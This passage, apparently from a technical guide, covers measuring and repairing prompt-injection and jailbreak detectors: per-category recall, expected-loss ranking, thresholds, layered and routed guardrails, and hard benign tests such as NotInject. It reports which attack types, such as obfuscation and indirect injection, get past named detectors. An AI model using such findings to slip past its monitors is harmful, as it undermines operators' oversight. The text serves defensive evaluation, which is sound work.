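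A large family can contain less evidence than its size suggests. All 500 SAA prompts use the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a second set with 850 harmful requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama-3, so its failure wasn't limited to one request. The 100% for Mistral is less reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds, which changed the stored prompts among other things, recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30%.

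They also tried to fix the SAA misses by replacing 200 of MTK's 600 stored malicious prompts with ones that resemble SAA. The table shows averages over three sets of stored prompts, again at the 5% target.

| Model | SAA recall, before | SAA recall, after | Mean of the other 11, before | Mean of the other 11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
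| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On the first three models, the mean over all 12 families rose by one to three points because a large gain on SAA outweighed losses on the other families. An evaluator who tracked only the average would miss those losses, and an operator who seldom receives SAA attacks would be worse off after the change. On Mistral, the replacement reduced recall on SAA as well.

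The attacks were published prompts that nobody had tuned against the detectors, so recall could be lower against an attacker who adapts. The researchers adapted some of the other detectors themselves, so these results are a poor basis for ranking products.

### Which categories to average over

A breakdown can reveal only the differences that its categories capture. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested injection detectors on several subject areas. One detector, a small language model they trained, caught only 43.5% of attacks in code but nearly all the attacks elsewhere. An attack in code can use almost any technique, so sorting the same attacks by technique could spread those misses over several categories, each with moderately low recall.

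False alarms need a similar breakdown, because the pooled false-positive rate is also an average, weighted by the number of harmless texts in each area. A detector based on word frequencies flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts in the same benchmark, while its recall on attacks in that area was unchanged.

Guardrails that judge harmful content can also perform unevenly across kinds of harm. One may recognise hate speech reliably but often miss impersonation. Both would count as direct jailbreaks under the seven categories here, so an operator whose written policy covers several kinds of harm should compute recall for each kind too.

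The labels also need clear definitions. In the MCP audit's second set of labels, "semantic attacks" account for 62% of C1's misses and 71% of C2's, but the collection doesn't define a semantic attack or explain how it differs from a prompt injection. Without a definition, a developer can't tell what kind of training example or extra information would reduce those misses.

### When attacks have several labels

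The identity fails if an attack can belong to more than one category, because the sum then counts some catches twice. For example, a caught attack that uses both indirect injection and obfuscation would be counted once in each category.

| Labels | Attacks | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection only | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Obfuscation only | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Both | 20 | 4 | 20% |
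| Total | 100 | 74 | 74% |

Recall is 58 out of 80, or 72.5%, for all attacks with the indirect injection label, and 20 out of 40, or 50%, for all attacks with the obfuscation label. Putting these figures into the identity gives 0.80 × 0.725 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.78, but pooled recall is 0.74. The extra 0.04 comes from the four attacks with both labels that the guardrail caught, which are counted twice.

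The categories also overlap among the misses. Of the 26 attacks the guardrail missed, 22 involve indirect injection and 20 involve obfuscation, so fixing every obfuscation miss would also fix 16 of the indirect ones, leaving six.

If each combination of labels is its own category, the weighted average of the categories' recalls again equals the overall recall: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.74. This also locates the problem more accurately. The 50% recall for obfuscation combines 80% for attacks that were only disguised with 20% for attacks that were disguised and placed in outside material. The guardrail may have missed more of the second kind because the application decodes users' messages but not documents.

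Seven labels allow 127 combinations, so most tests would have only a handful of attacks in each. A practical compromise is to report recall for each label and for the few combinations with enough attacks to give a useful bound, then put the rest in one group.

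## Choosing what to fix

Which category to fix first depends on how often each kind of attack arrives, how often the guardrail misses it, how often a miss leads to harm, and how severe that harm is. The category with the highest miss rate therefore isn't always the first priority.

### Ranking categories by expected loss

Multiplying four estimates gives a figure for each category:

expected loss = attacks per month × miss rate × share of misses that succeed × cost of each success

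Suppose an office assistant receives about a million inputs a month, and each attack has only one label, so no loss is counted twice.

| Category | Attacks a month | Miss rate | Misses that succeed | Cost of each success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool abuse | 10 | 60% | 25% | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Indirect injection | 40 | 50% | 10% | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Multi-turn staging | 20 | 50% | 20% | $500 | $1,000 |
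| Roleplay | 300 | 30% | 20% | $50 | $900 |
| Direct jailbreak | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | $50 | $250 |
| Obfuscation | 100 | 80% | 5% | $50 | $200 |
| Prompt leakage | 200 | 40% | 50% | $5 | $200 |

Obfuscation has the highest miss rate, and roleplay has the most misses, at 90 a month. Tool abuse has only six misses but causes about 70% of the total loss.

The number of attacks is the hardest figure to estimate. One method is to divide confirmed catches by recall. If staff confirm four tool-abuse attacks among the blocked inputs and recall is 40%, the estimate is 4 / 0.40 = 10. But four catches are a small sample, consistent with about 3 to 26 attacks a month. At the low end, the expected loss is still slightly above $4,000, so tool abuse narrowly remains first.

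Some harms, such as help with a weapon, can't sensibly be given a numerical value. The operator can leave these out of the ranking and set a maximum miss rate for them instead.

A repair also has costs. Halving the tool-abuse misses would save $7,500 a month. If the same change raised the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, which at $10 each would cost about $10,000, more than the repair saved. *RADE* (2026), a framework for estimating such costs, includes retries and human review along with the expected cost of each kind of failure.

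### Matching the repair to the cause

Two misses in the same category can need different repairs, so the analyst should look at what caused each one.

| Cause of the miss | Repair | Evidence that the repair fits |
|---|---|---|
| The attack scored just below the threshold | Lower the threshold | Most misses score higher than nearly all harmless texts |
| The guardrail had all the facts but didn't recognise the wording or the harm | Add training data | People can label the attack from the same input |
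| The guardrail lacked the author, the user's request or earlier messages | Supply more context | People need that information to label the attack |
| The guardrail can't interpret this kind of text | Add a decoder or a second guardrail | The addition catches attacks that the first guardrail missed |
| Nothing the application knows separates the attack from normal use | Limit what the model may do | People disagree even when they have all the records |

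### When a lower threshold helps

An operator who can send doubtful inputs to a reviewer can calculate a threshold from two costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a system with accurate probabilities should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least

1 − cost of escalating / cost of a wrong action

If a review costs $2 and a missed attack costs $100, the guardrail should escalate any input with more than a 2% chance of being an attack. This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, and the expected cost rises if the guardrail's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, uses the same two costs but chooses the threshold by testing it on held-out data.

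Even a threshold of 0.02 may be too high to catch many attacks. Lan and colleagues at eBay tested four detectors on 47,611 examples. The attacks that the 86M Prompt Guard missed had an average score of 0.011.

| Detector | Attacks missed at a threshold of 0.5 | Harmless inputs flagged at 0.5 | Attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as a judge | 17.1% | 13.0% | 8.4% |
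| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.8% | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.2% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

Both Prompt Guard models missed more than 90% of attacks while flagging at least 10% of harmless inputs, so lowering their thresholds would add to an already high number of false alarms. No detector caught many attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate (last column).

Lan and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which makes a detector's scores less extreme without changing their order. It raised the average score of the 86M model's misses from 0.011 to 0.287, but the model still missed all of them at a threshold of 0.5.

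### What it took to miss only 1% of attacks

In a second experiment, a small detector handled the inputs it was most certain about and sent the rest to the GPT-5.5 judge. The combined system's miss rate fell to 1% only when more than 91.8% of inputs went to the judge. At that point, the system was blocking 41% to 46% of harmless inputs.

The judge's threshold explains many of those false alarms. Lan and colleagues set it at 0.053, where the judge missed no attacks in a calibration set but flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples.

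The escalation figure depends heavily on the mix of inputs, and 88% of the test examples were attacks. If the first detector blocks none of them, catching 99% of the attacks requires sending at least 87% of all inputs to the judge. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks, but the escalation rate could still be high. Even if every attack in the test went to the judge, the published counts imply that at least 31% of the harmless inputs went there too.

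The "over 90%" miss rates mainly reflect BIPIA, which supplied 86% of the attacks. The calibration errors in the paper imply that the 86M Prompt Guard gave BIPIA attacks an average score below 0.02 and the direct attacks in Tensor Trust about 0.82. An operator worried about direct attacks could therefore get much better results from the same detector.

### Adding context without checking everything twice

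*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic added context to a guardrail against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. The reply classifier could miss a disguised reply whose meaning was clear only alongside the prompt, so Anthropic replaced both with one classifier that reads the prompt and reply together.

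Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the new one would have two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different models.

The new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair. To reduce the computation, Anthropic put a probe that needs little computing power in front of a later classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. These rates are far lower than those in Lan and colleagues' test, but this guardrail covers a narrow set of harms and most of its traffic was presumably harmless.

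### When a second guardrail helps

A second guardrail reduces misses only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two guardrails read the same inputs and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each guardrail misses 20% of attacks.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both |
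|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If two guardrails' misses have a correlation of 1, the second misses exactly the same attacks as the first, so it adds cost and possibly false alarms but no protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that researchers can measure overlap in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Measure | Attacks used | Question it answers |
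|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | A separate attack adapted to each safeguard | Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past both? |
| Prompt-level co-failure | The same prompts for both | Do both miss the same inputs, as in the formula? |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks adapted to the whole system | How often does an attack get past everything? |

Researchers tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open model, using 100 harmful requests. An automated search wrote a disguised prompt for each request, and the researchers repeated the search three times. Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. A safety model with eight billion parameters reduced the success rate to 3%. A method that answers several altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made little or no difference.

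On the first measure, correlations between pairs that excluded the safety model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard had a similarly high average correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered, so the same ones tend to succeed whatever safeguard is in place. On the second measure, four of the seven safeguards blocked at most 30 of 800 shared prompts, so they could add almost nothing to any combination.

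This table covers the third measure. The prediction counts a request as successful only if it got past every safeguard when the researchers attacked each one separately.

| Combination | Best safeguard alone | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters for unusual text | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| A probe and a prompt that encourages refusals | 73% | 67% | 76% |
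| A filter and the majority vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six without the safety model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair. The six-safeguard system did better than its strongest safeguard, but by less than half of what the separate tests predicted. However, none of the pairs included the safety model, and most combined safeguards that barely worked, so the experiment can't show whether two effective guardrails would overlap as much.

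The full system also refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the model alone. When each safeguard was tested alone, at least one refused 60% of the prompts. The additional refusals came from interactions between safeguards, so an operator has to test for false alarms on the complete system.

The safety model's result also depended on the attack. When another language model rewrote the requests, 19% of attacks succeeded, although this method tried about one thirtieth as many prompts. In general, a fixed test set doesn't measure how well a guardrail will do against an attacker who adapts to it.

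Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the scores from a probe and a text classifier, two guardrails that work differently. At the same refusal rate, the combination stopped more attacks than either guardrail alone, and more than two text classifiers combined. The probe's and classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

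### Combining judges in Singapore

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, uses an LLM judge to protect public service chatbots. The judge must set aside any fictional or academic framing, identify the underlying request, and criticise its first verdict before giving a final one. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tests it on 770 harmless messages from real chatbot traffic and 159 generated attacks. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

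| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in use, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 86.8% | 3.9% | 1.5 |
| The same judge prompt with GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 0.4% | 4.0 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.04 |
| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.04 |

Le and colleagues then combined the scores of two to four judges. The best single judge had an F1 of 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best group of three 0.901. Only four of the ten pairs beat their stronger member, and every group of four did worse than the best three judges within it.

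A rise from 0.880 to 0.901 means about six fewer errors in 929 messages. The higher score is also the best of 25 combinations, so some of the gain may be luck. All the judges had the same instructions, which may have led them to make similar mistakes. GovTech's live service uses a single judge, and the small gain may not justify paying for three for an operator in a similar position.

### Routing attacks to specialists

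Another option is to send each input only to the guardrails trained for the kind of risk it poses. RouteGuard, the system in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, uses a language model to choose among five specialist guardrails for areas such as cybersecurity and agent safety. Inputs that the router classifies as safe skip the specialists, so a routing mistake can cause a miss.

On data from familiar sources, RouteGuard's average F1 over 15 harm categories was 71.0%, compared with 70.5% for the best single guardrail trained on the same data. On two unfamiliar sources, it was 30.4%, compared with 28.9%. RouteGuard also correctly labelled 87.1% of the texts from those two sources as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.8% for the best single guardrail.

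The gains varied by area. The agent-safety specialist had an F1 of 94.4% on its own categories, compared with 80.6% for a general guardrail of the same size. The specialist for non-violent misconduct did slightly worse than the general one. An operator could therefore add a specialist only for the category that causes the most harm.

Specialists also make it easier to cover a new threat. RouteGuard trains a new specialist, leaves the existing ones unchanged, and updates the router with examples from every area. In its experiments, a single guardrail trained on one area after another became worse at identifying the categories overall.

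### Checking that new training data didn't just raise suspicion

Training on more attacks can also cause more false alarms, as it did for Reflect-Guard and HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Hard benign examples can reveal this even when ordinary harmless text doesn't.

Li and Liu (2024) created NotInject for this purpose in *InjecGuard*. They compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts to find words, such as "ignore", that are more typical of attacks. A language model then wrote NotInject's 339 texts, each containing one to three of these words, and people checked them. Li and Liu's examples of harmless questions include whether a programmer can ignore a warning in their code.

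They also used NotInject to test changes to their own detector, InjecGuard.

| Version of InjecGuard | Attacks caught | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | NotInject texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 70.2% | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| With extra attacks in 17 formats | 76.0% | 18.6% | 35.7% |
| With extra attacks and harmless texts containing trigger words | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Adding attacks improved the first two results, so a team without NotInject would have considered the change a success. The third column shows that the detector had also become more likely to flag text because it contained particular words.

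To fix this, Li and Liu gave the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it labelled as attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, added them to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell by almost two thirds, and recall rose slightly. The improvement may be smaller on other texts, because the same language model wrote both NotInject and the new training examples, apparently with the same instructions.

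Newer guardrails do much better on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the NotInject texts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. For IBM's Granite, the rates were 1.8% and 10.6%. ShieldGemma flagged none, but a guardrail that passed every input would also score perfectly. NotInject has also been public since 2024, so it is worth writing new hard benign examples from the operator's own traffic.

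### Limiting the damage from a miss

The other repairs are meant to reduce the miss rate, but an operator can also make each miss less harmful. In the invented example, 1.5 tool-abuse attacks succeed each month at a cost of $10,000 each. If the payment software requires staff approval for any payment over $100, and staff reject the fraudulent ones, the expected monthly loss falls from $15,000 to at most $150. Approving 500 legitimate payments at $2 each would cost $1,000 a month, so the limit would still save at least $13,850 a month without improving the guardrail.
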